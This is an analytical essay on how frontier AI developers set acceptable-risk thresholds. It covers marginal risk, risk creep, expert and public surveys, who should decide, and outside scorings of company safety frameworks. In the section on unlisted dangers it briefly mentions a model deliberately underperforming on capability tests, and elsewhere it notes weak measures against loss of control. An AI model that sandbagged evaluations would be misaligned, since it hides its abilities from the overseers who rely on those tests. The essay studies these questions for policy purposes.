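A developer may also argue that the danger will exist whether or not it releases its model. Suppose a rival of Kestrel's developer already sells Osprey, a model that creates a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Most people who would misuse Kestrel could use Osprey instead, so with both on sale the total rises only to 1.04 in 20,000. Kestrel's marginal risk is the difference, or 1 in 500,000 a year.

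The argument has some force. If Kestrel's developer holds its model back, sick people lose a useful research tool and the world is hardly any safer. Customers may move to Osprey, whose safeguards are worse. Anthropic has accepted a version of this reasoning by making some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

But Osprey's developer can also claim that its model makes little difference, because most attackers would switch to Kestrel if it withdrew Osprey. Each company would be right about its own decision, yet the whole risk would disappear if both withdrew their models. Marginal risk measures what one company can change by acting alone, so it is a poor guide to what the industry or a government could achieve.

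Small additions also accumulate. Suppose every developer accepts a new model if it raises the total risk by no more than a tenth, and the total starts at Osprey's 1 in 20,000. After eight releases that each add the full tenth, the total is about 1 in 9,300, which is over the limit that Kestrel's developer set for its own model. After 25, it is about 1 in 1,850, nearly eleven times the starting risk. No developer broke the rule, because each measured the increase from the risk left by the previous release. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep".

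A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold, keeps rivals' later models from changing the comparison. OpenAI therefore can't call a dangerous ability harmless just because a rival's model already has it. But the baseline becomes less relevant every year. By 2035, a developer might have to guard an ability that any student could get from free programs.

A fixed starting point for measuring ability also doesn't limit the total risk from all developers. If ten companies each released a model that added a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, each would be well within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but their combined risk would be 1 in 5,000. Limiting the total would require someone to add up the risks across companies, which a policy covering one company's models can't do.

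### What specialists would accept

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists how to set such limits. The researchers came from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 experts, most from the OECD's own AI network, and 166 took part. Participants were fairly evenly divided among universities, government, business and civil society, though almost two-thirds lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. They could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

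Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (mean score 1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and they firmly rejected letting AI companies set the thresholds alone (−1.43). The table shows their views on limits for risk itself.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
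| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms need different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Expert opinion should inform the thresholds | 0.63 |
| Thresholds in other safety-critical industries should inform them | 0.61 |
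| Cost-benefit analysis should inform them | 0.59 |
| The risks people accept in everyday life should inform them | −0.02 |

The participants therefore supported a system very similar to the three regions of British nuclear regulation, but they were much less sure where the boundaries should be. They mildly supported borrowing thresholds from other industries but agreed slightly more strongly (0.82) that those thresholds may not suit AI. Nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement.

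Participants also hesitated to bar companies from deploying any model that exceeds a risk threshold. The mean response was exactly zero, mainly because participants distrusted current risk estimates. Many worried that companies would play down risks to stay within the limit (1.44), and a strict rule could make this worse. If Kestrel's staff knew that an estimate of 1 in 9,000 would cancel the launch and 1 in 11,000 would not, they would be under pressure to find the smaller risk. When a model exceeds the threshold, participants preferred that the company examine it more closely before deploying it (1.49).

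They disagreed most about thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. They also disagreed about whether reaching a capability threshold should be a factor in deciding to pause development. Support for a pause was higher if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place (0.83).

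Participants from business were less supportive than the others of deriving capability thresholds from an unacceptable level of risk (−0.08, compared with 0.70). If that reflects opinion inside AI companies, it may help explain why developers publish capability thresholds but not the level of risk they consider unacceptable. But only about a fifth of participants worked in business, and not all of those worked for AI developers. Schuett and colleagues also caution that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

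The researchers ran a public consultation alongside the survey, from late July to the start of October 2024. The organisers advertised the consultation through a blog post, email and LinkedIn. Anyone who logged in to the OECD's AI website could answer its six open questions, and 45 people did, including at least three who also took part in the expert survey. Among other things, the questions asked which publications on risk thresholds people had found useful, and participants recommended 79, including 37 academic papers.

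The respondents were mostly people who already followed AI policy closely. Fourteen wanted thresholds that accounted for where a system is used and how many people it reaches, so Kestrel in one laboratory would be treated differently from Kestrel on every phone. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, though one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." But none of the six questions was about what chance of a catastrophe people would accept.

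### What the public would accept

There is very little direct evidence on how much AI risk the public would accept. The best comes from a survey of 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), who worked on the survey, reports it in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. The technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

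Half the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Unlike the questions in most polls on AI, these required respondents to weigh a danger against a benefit or a delay.

The 1% result shows that the public is divided. Presumably many in the other half would accept the risk for such large benefits, or weren't sure. Those benefits were also far greater and more certain than any company can promise from its next model, so a person who would accept a 1% risk to solve climate change might refuse a 0.01% risk for a better chatbot.

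In the same survey, 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. This is hard to turn into a limit for AI, though it sounds far more demanding than a limit of 1%. Noetel gives aviation's risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If Kestrel held 100 million conversations a day and each carried the same risk, about 1,200 people would die each year, eight times as many as in aviation. Respondents probably had neither figure in mind. They were more likely saying that AI should be very safe, which people can agree with without giving anything up.

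Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying has a similar problem. Multiplying aviation's 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, roughly the five airliner crashes a day that he asks readers to imagine. The comparison again uses expected deaths, and seems to turn forecasts of a rare catastrophe, which he puts at 2% to 12% by 2100, into a steady yearly toll. It conveys the scale of the forecasts well, but five crashes a day would be very different from a small chance that millions die at once.

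A small yearly risk can add up to one that many people would refuse. If Kestrel's developer ran a 1 in 10,000 risk every year for 75 years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 0.75%. That is close to the 1% that half the Australians rejected, assuming they thought of it as a total over several decades. If five developers each ran the same risk independently, the chance would be nearly 4%. The comparison is rough, and the respondents may have been imagining something much worse than a thousand deaths, which would make Kestrel's limit less alarming.

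Nobody can do the same calculation for OpenAI, because it doesn't say what probability it considers acceptable. Its limit could be stricter than the Australians would ask for, or far looser. Readers have to trust that "acceptable levels" would be acceptable to them, and only 23% of the respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. There is a more specific reason to expect disagreement with Anthropic. It lets benefits count in favour of accepting a risk, while half the respondents refused a 1% risk for benefits larger than any developer is offering. How serious the disagreement is depends on how much risk Anthropic would accept for a given benefit. If the company published an example with numbers, researchers could ask the public whether they would accept it.

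## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Suppose Anthropic published a numerical example of how much risk it accepts, and most people said they would accept less. Anthropic could still reply that the decision was its own to make. Whether it would be right is a question of legitimacy. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a legitimate decision as one that people accept as fair and well considered, even if they disagree with the result.

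One argument for giving outsiders a share in the decision has four premises:

1. Frontier developers put people who have not agreed to it at risk of severe harm.
2. People at serious risk have a claim to share in deciding how much risk is acceptable.
3. At present, company officers make that decision.
4. No public body makes it on people's behalf.

If all four are true, developers' safety policies lack a justification they need. The policies might still set sensible limits, just as a stranger could repair someone's car well without permission.

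### Have people agreed to the risk?

People don't agree to the risk by using a developer's products. Someone who asks Kestrel for a recipe hasn't agreed to a 1 in 30,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack, and cancelling her subscription wouldn't protect her. Benefiting from Kestrel isn't consent either, just as a patient treated against his will doesn't consent by being cured. So a developer can't dismiss her objections, or those of a neighbour who has never used Kestrel, just because its medicines may help them both.

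Most people haven't agreed to the risk from AI development, but their lack of consent can't by itself show that a developer has done something wrong. People also haven't agreed to the risk from their neighbours' driving. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if everyone could veto the risks that others impose, the result would be "a society of stalemates", in which we could all block each other's cars and coal fires.

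Hansson instead starts from a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. This right holds unless something overrides it. He then looks for the conditions that override it.

| Someone may impose a risk on a person only if... | Hansson's assessment |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | One person could profit from another's danger |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | This would stop all car traffic and almost all technology |
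| she gains more than she risks, either directly or from a system in which several people run the same risk | People could trade the risks of each other's driving, but not different kinds of risk |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could run most of the risks and gain very little |
| that system is also equitable | His preliminary proposal |

The condition in the top row resembles Anthropic's stated aim of making sure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Hansson's example of a gas leak in a factory shows why adding up benefits and costs may not be enough. A manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks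 a rational manager could still refuse, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

Under Hansson's own proposal, Kestrel's developer would have to consider who benefits. A farmer who never uses AI might benefit from a vaccine that Kestrel helped design. But if the vaccine is sold only in rich countries and an engineered disease could reach her village, the arrangement isn't equitable, no matter how many lives the vaccine saves elsewhere.

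The developer could also object that the risk to each person is too small to need justifying. Suppose an attack would kill 30,000 people in a country of 60 million. Each resident's risk from Kestrel is then 1 in 60 million a year, or about 1 in 800,000 over 75 years. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed cut-offs, below which a risk of death is too low to be of concern, are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Kestrel's lifetime risk falls between them. But if the staff had started from their more pessimistic guess about attacks, the lifetime risk would be 1 in 80,000, which is too high under either proposal. Someone has to choose both the cut-off and the estimate, so the objection still leaves open who should decide.

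Hansson's proposal concerns how a society distributes risks and benefits, so it doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. A wise and generous company could in principle meet his condition without consulting anyone, so the claim that outsiders should share in the decision needs another argument.

### Do people at risk have a claim to a say?

Political theorists often invoke the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

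*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas uses an enormous gun to fire sulphur into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, the people in the path of the storms would seem to have a legitimate complaint. A frontier developer is also a private party whose decision could affect people everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because the billionaire's project is sure to harm some people, while Kestrel will probably never cause an attack.

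The principle is awkward to apply when deciding who should be included. According to Fung and Gray, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The political scientist Robert Dahl liked the principle but worried about such results. He recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't settle who belongs in which electorate, which was its original purpose. Dahl and Goodin were writing about government decisions. Other theorists have extended the principle to companies, so anyone who applies it to Kestrel is relying on the extended version.

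Future people raise another problem, because nobody can ask them how much risk they would accept. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. If he is right, developers don't have to find someone to vote on behalf of people living in 2200. But his argument wouldn't tell a developer how much weight to give a disaster that left no later generations.

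These problems count against giving everyone in the world an equal vote on each model, but they count much less against giving outsiders some share in the decision, which is all the argument claims. Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a requirement that decision-makers review the effects on outsiders. They add that one can use the principle modestly, as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision harms people who have no influence over it. The farmer could have her interests represented without voting on Kestrel. A company's inability to include everyone doesn't seem a good reason to include only its own officers.

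The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a more basic objection in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), arguing that the call for broad public participation in AI doesn't meet any real need for legitimation. One reading is that governments must justify themselves to citizens because they can force people to obey, whereas a company just offers a product. This seems right for most decisions about AI, such as how a chatbot formats a table. It is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because the farmer can't refuse her share of the danger from Kestrel, just as she can't refuse to pay tax.

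### Can the public judge a risk it doesn't understand?

Most people know very little about virology or computer security, so they would probably estimate the danger from Kestrel poorly. This is a serious objection to letting the public estimate risks, but estimating a risk is different from deciding whether it is worth taking. Two imaginary companies illustrate the difference.

Rowan employs excellent experts and consults nobody else. The experts correctly estimate that its new model carries a 1 in 30,000 yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack. Rowan's managers consider this low enough and release the model. Linden asks every adult in the country how much risk to accept, and most choose a limit of 1 in 10,000. Linden adopts the limit but employs bad analysts, who estimate its model's risk at 1 in 50,000 when it is really 1 in 2,000. Linden therefore releases a model with five times the risk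 the public agreed to.

Most people would rightly prefer Rowan's model to Linden's. Linden's consultation was sincere, but its analysts' mistake kept it from achieving its purpose. Anyone who wants the public to have a say in how much risk is acceptable should therefore also want good experts, because a limit is useless if nobody can tell whether a model is within it.

Now suppose Rowan builds a second model, and its experts again estimate the risk correctly, this time at 1 in 1,500 a year. The managers decide that the benefits are worth it. The same public would have refused, since the risk is nearly seven times its limit, even though the experts made no scientific mistake. Rowan's experts know better than the farmer how likely an attack is, but not how much danger her family should bear for the sake of other people's medicines. Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, similarly argues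 that good collective decisions about AI need people's values as well as technical expertise.

Estimating a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable aren't completely separate tasks. Hansson imagines a man who checks a revolver and says he knows it is empty. Someone then points it at the man's head and asks to pull the trigger. The man refuses, which isn't irrational, because people reasonably want more certainty when more is at stake. Kestrel's staff face the same issue when they can't tell whether the chance of an attack without safeguards is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200. Choosing which figure to act on is partly a choice about how cautious to be with other people's lives. The public should therefore also have a say in how strong the evidence of safety must be.

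People outside a company also can't tell whether its experts are as good as Rowan's. Hansson points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. So a person who distrusts an estimate of 1 in 30,000 may understand the situation perfectly well.

Another objection is that public opinion shifts. People's answers changed from one day to the next in some of OpenAI's grant projects, so a single poll shouldn't decide whether Kestrel goes on sale. But developers change their minds too, as Anthropic's nine versions of its policy show. If opinions are unstable, it makes sense to give people time and information before asking them, and to ask again every few years.

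The Frontier Model Forum writes that people in different countries generally recognise the extreme risks in safety policies, whereas culture may affect how they see other risks from AI. This is a reason to think that public input matters less for catastrophes than for other harms. But people who agree that an outcome such as an engineered pandemic would be terrible can still disagree about how small its chance must be. In Noetel's survey, half of the Australians refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for very large benefits.

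### Who decides now?

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make "the ultimate determination" on whether to go ahead.

In its report on safety policies, the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, considers what level of risk is acceptable and how to weigh it against the benefits. It concludes that "the ultimate determination of acceptable risk-benefit tradeoffs requires inclusive public discourse", along with input from diverse stakeholders and suitable governance structures. It gives developers the smaller role of being open about their thresholds and how they make decisions.

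These statements don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic's officers are deciding about their own models, while the Forum is describing how society should eventually settle the question. But until society does, the officers settle it in practice each time they approve a release. The Forum's statement is a significant concession from a body of developers, but the Forum doesn't say who should organise the discussion or what its members should do if the public wants a stricter limit than theirs.

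The officers know the models best and can act quickly when something goes wrong, which is a reason to leave the decision with them, but they are also under commercial pressure. Seger and colleagues compare AI developers to BP before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. They blame the spill largely on decisions to cut costs, even though BP presumably knew more about its well than anyone else.

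### Has a public body already decided?

Governments leave many decisions about risk to companies, and voters can remove a government that delegates too much. One could therefore argue that elected governments have delegated the decision about AI risk to the developers. Himmelreich makes the related argument that wider participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing governance.

However, when a government delegates a decision, it normally takes some action. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, publishes its own targets for reactor designs. Without something like this, a company can't tell whether the government has approved its limit or just hasn't considered it. In Fung and Gray's example, the billionaire can go ahead because Texas is too libertarian to care and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice, but few people would say that either government had given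 permission.

New laws probably don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic notes that laws such as California's SB 53, which covers frontier AI, define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, but defining a catastrophe doesn't limit how likely one can be. OpenAI leaves "acceptable levels" of risk undefined even in the framework it wrote for Californian and EU rules. It would probably have used a legal maximum probability if there were one.

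A defender of these laws could reply that legislators are entitled to require openness from companies instead of setting a limit. I think this is the best objection to the whole argument.

If a legislature had considered a limit on risk and knowingly left the choice to developers, its citizens would have had a say through their representatives. The developers' policies would then have some of the justification that, according to the argument, they lack. The farmer still wouldn't have had a say if she lived in another country.

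Researchers who disagree about public participation often agree that public institutions should have a larger role. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Until regulators do so, they advise companies to define their own risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of involving more people in more decisions. Ziosi and colleagues say that how to define acceptable risk is still an open question, and that affected members of the public should be among those who help answer it.

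Himmelreich also objects that participation uses a lot of resources. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares this worry and prefers indirect democratic oversight, though it also suggests that AI could make participation less resource-intensive. The time needed depends on what people have to decide. If 200 people spend a weekend discussing one model, that takes 400 person-days. If ten developers each held such a forum for five releases a year, the total would be 20,000 person-days a year. A single 400-person-day forum could instead recommend a limit for all 50 releases, which a regulator could then apply. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but warn against rejecting it too early. They identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but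 mistaken.

### Access and consultation are not the same as power

When companies say they are "democratising AI", they sometimes mean something other than giving people a share in decisions. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase: helping more people use AI, helping more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing influence over how AI is governed. These goals can conflict. For example, few people need a drug discovery tool, but many could be harmed if someone used it to design toxins, so a public with real influence might vote to restrict access.

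Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". As Seger and colleagues point out, he was defending his company's choice to let anyone download its image model and did not explain who should make such choices. If Kestrel's developer published the model's weights, it would give everyone access but also make an irreversible decision on everyone's behalf. Sharing the profits could make the distribution of risk and benefit fairer, as Hansson's proposal requires, while leaving all the decisions to the company.

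Consulting people can also fail to give them influence. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways people take part in AI. Some do work that improves the systems, often without knowing it, as when people using Google Maps produce the movement data behind its traffic predictions. Others give their views in short consultations. A few form long-term partnerships with designers to share knowledge and work towards fair outcomes. Sloane and colleagues warn that consultations can become a performance. For example, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them may ignore what people ask for. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how large American companies involved office workers in designing technology in the 1970s and 1980s. This improved the products but was very unlikely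 to give the workers any power.

These criticisms are mostly about product design, and people who advise on a chatbot's manners may not mind having little power. The stakes are higher with catastrophic risk. A developer that held a public forum on Kestrel and then ignored it might have a weaker claim to legitimacy than one that held no forum, because it would know that people objected. The developer might also persuade legislators that the public had already had its say.

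*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a set of "Democracy Levels", milestones that organisations can use to judge how democratic their decisions are. For Kestrel, a simple test would be what happens if the forum says no to a release. If the developer may release the model anyway without giving a reason, the participants have only been consulted. If it must publicly explain its decision, they have some influence. If it can't release the model until it meets their limit, they share in the decision.

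Seger and colleagues note that companies can voluntarily delegate decisions to representative groups. They think such groups have a stronger claim to legitimacy than volunteers, who select themselves. But a developer would find it hard to keep delegating if its competitors did not. If Kestrel's forum set a limit of 1 in 100,000 and the company obeyed, Osprey's developer could keep selling a model with a risk of 1 in 20,000 and take Kestrel's customers. The public would then have no say over the more dangerous model. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not committing alone to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. Such competition is a good reason for a public body to set a limit for every developer, but not for each company to keep choosing its own limit in private.

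## How outside assessors score the policies

Although no public body has yet set a limit on risk, several groups of specialists have listed what a good safety policy would contain and checked the companies' documents against their lists. Most of the scores they gave are low.

### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, has scored the policies in the most detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve policies against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification (finding dangers), risk analysis (setting limits and thresholds), risk treatment (safeguards), and risk governance (who makes decisions and who checks them).

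For each criterion, a policy could receive one of seven marks, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% if it covered the subject in an exemplary way. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher marked the first three groups of criteria, another marked governance, and two more checked that the marks were consistent. Stelling and colleagues published a reason for each of the 780 marks, with quotations, so a company that objects can see which sentence lowered its score.

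| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
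| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median total score is 18%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, so G42's ranking deserves some caution.

Some marks were high. OpenAI got 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic got 90% for letting staff report breaches anonymously and protecting them from retaliation. Amazon got 74% for measures against theft of its models, because its policy has nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards.

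No company scored more than 10% for searching for kinds of risk not yet identified. Measures against loss of control scored a median of 6%, because the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed. None stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before they considered it unacceptable. OpenAI got 10% for quantifying severity but not likelihood. Kestrel's developer, with its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, would have scored higher than all twelve on this point.

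Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best mark any company received on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median. The paper's discussion and conclusion give 51% instead. The difference comes entirely from risk analysis, where the discussion puts the best available score at 28% rather than 39%. The component marks in the appendix give 39%, so 54% is the better figure.

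On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers consider the most advanced (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company that wanted to build this imaginary policy would therefore have to borrow from outside that group. Naver, a South Korean internet company, says it will test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. The chipmaker NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

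One possible explanation is that companies without dangerous models can more easily make ambitious promises, because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, 54% may be harder to reach than it looks, since no company has had to keep all the best promises at once.

### How much one sentence is worth

The weights determine how much a company's score rises when it improves a particular part of its policy. One criterion is whether the company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 25% on it.

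The four companies' 25% score is for one of three equally weighted criteria for defining a risk tolerance. The other two require a probability, and all four companies scored zero on both, so their mark for defining a tolerance is a third of 25%, or about 8%. That mark counts for 80% of a broader mark for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance, and all four scored zero there too, so their broader mark is about 7%.

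That mark makes up 35% of the risk analysis score, which makes up a quarter of the total. Anthropic's description of acceptable risk therefore contributes about 0.6 of its 34 points. If the company published a complete numerical limit for every risk it covers, its total would rise by a little over 6 points, to about 41%.

A promise to stop development if safeguards fall short is worth even less, at most 3.25 points out of 100. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic half of those points for the May 2025 version of its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. If it lost all its points for this criterion and nothing else changed, its total would fall from 34% to just under 33%. That drop would seem far too small to someone who regarded the promise to pause as the whole point of the policy.

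### When a company rewrites its policy

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the researchers could score the changes. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. By August it promised only that it might give vetted testers fuller versions of its publications, and it had changed "would" to "may" in several other places. It lost marks for outside checks and for how it would respond to incidents.

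The older version of Google DeepMind's safety policy gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerously fast AI progress. The newer version refers only to "historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who would decide.

Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes. A company might have good reasons, such as discovering that a threshold measured the wrong thing, but outsiders who see only the new wording can't tell whether that happened or the company found the old rule inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues contrast these cases with that of Anthropic, which explained at length why it dropped its unilateral pause. The explanation doesn't show that the decision was right, but it allows critics to dispute Anthropic's reasoning.

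### Grades for companies as a whole

Other assessors assess more than the policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year and says it wants to put pressure on their reputations. Seven volunteers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July. Most were academics who work on AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, but the panel also included Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode.

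The reviewers used published research, policies and news reports, as well as the companies' survey answers. The table shows the overall grades and scores (an A+ is 4.3), and the grades for three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
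| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the December 2025 edition to a C in this one, but its score was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. Anthropic's score was 0.04 below the cutoff for a B−.

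Existential safety, which concerns risks to humanity's survival, was the weakest area. The panel acknowledged constructive efforts, such as Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, but judged them "entirely inadequate". One complaint was that much of the companies' research is about detecting dangerous model behaviour, which doesn't by itself prevent it.

The reviewers also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving goalposts" by weakening or abandoning their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic some credit for explaining its change, but the reviewers counted the retreat against all four companies.

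Companies can answer the index's survey, which lets them describe practices that don't appear in any public document. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part for the first time in the December edition. The July edition records that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny US allegations that they have military ties.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that a company's grade doesn't certify that any particular model is safe. Kestrel's developer could get a B for publishing its test results promptly even if the results were alarming.

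### Dangers that nobody listed

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They argue that the policies treat a list of known dangers as if it were an estimate of the total risk. All three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, but they speak only for themselves.

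One review of five policies written between December 2023 and March 2025 compares developing frontier AI to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines she can detect, gets better at detecting them, and allows for the ones she still can't find. The review found some effort at the first task, less at the second and almost none at the third.

They argue that wording is part of the problem. Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose" a severe risk, but it should have written models that it assesses to pose one. The distinction matters because a test can miss an ability, especially if a model deliberately underperforms. A company that forgets this may assume that a model is safe because it passed the test.

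Collman and colleagues' clearest example is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. The company recognised that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous but made no commitments about it, saying the risk was too poorly understood. It also promised to make a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk isn't necessarily small. They would accept a well-supported claim that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion was below a stated figure.

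The three authors think that building superintelligence with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster. The argument about unlisted dangers doesn't depend on that belief, which many readers won't share. Suppose Kestrel's staff think there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a catastrophe by a route outside their threat model. Adding the residual risk of 1 in 30,000 from biological weapons brings the total to about 1 in 4,300. Kestrel is within its developer's limit if the staff count only the danger they listed, but the total risk is more than twice that limit.

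A company would have difficulty arriving at the 1 in 5,000 figure. Collman and colleagues say that a company should publish a number even if it is a guess, and update it as its understanding improves. This is better than leaving out the unlisted dangers, which amounts to guessing that they are negligible. But a guess that no test can contradict is the easiest kind for a company to adjust when a launch is at stake. Publishing the number would help mainly because critics could then ask how the company chose it.

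The companies have since addressed parts of this critique. OpenAI's compliance framework treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the overall risk from its models. The companies still mostly haven't met the demand for a number.

### What specialists already agreed on in 2023

Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria already had broad support in a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. In the survey, 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. On average, they agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight percent agreed that these companies should assess risks before release,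 test for dangerous abilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses, and have people try to make the models misbehave.

Companies have since written several of these practices into their policies. Most of the policies METR examined have capability thresholds, which are little use without tests for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored at least 50% on having clear rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model.

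AI developers have been slower to let outsiders check their work. G42 and Anthropic firmly promise regular outside reviews of whether they follow their policies, but most companies leave themselves more discretion. No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

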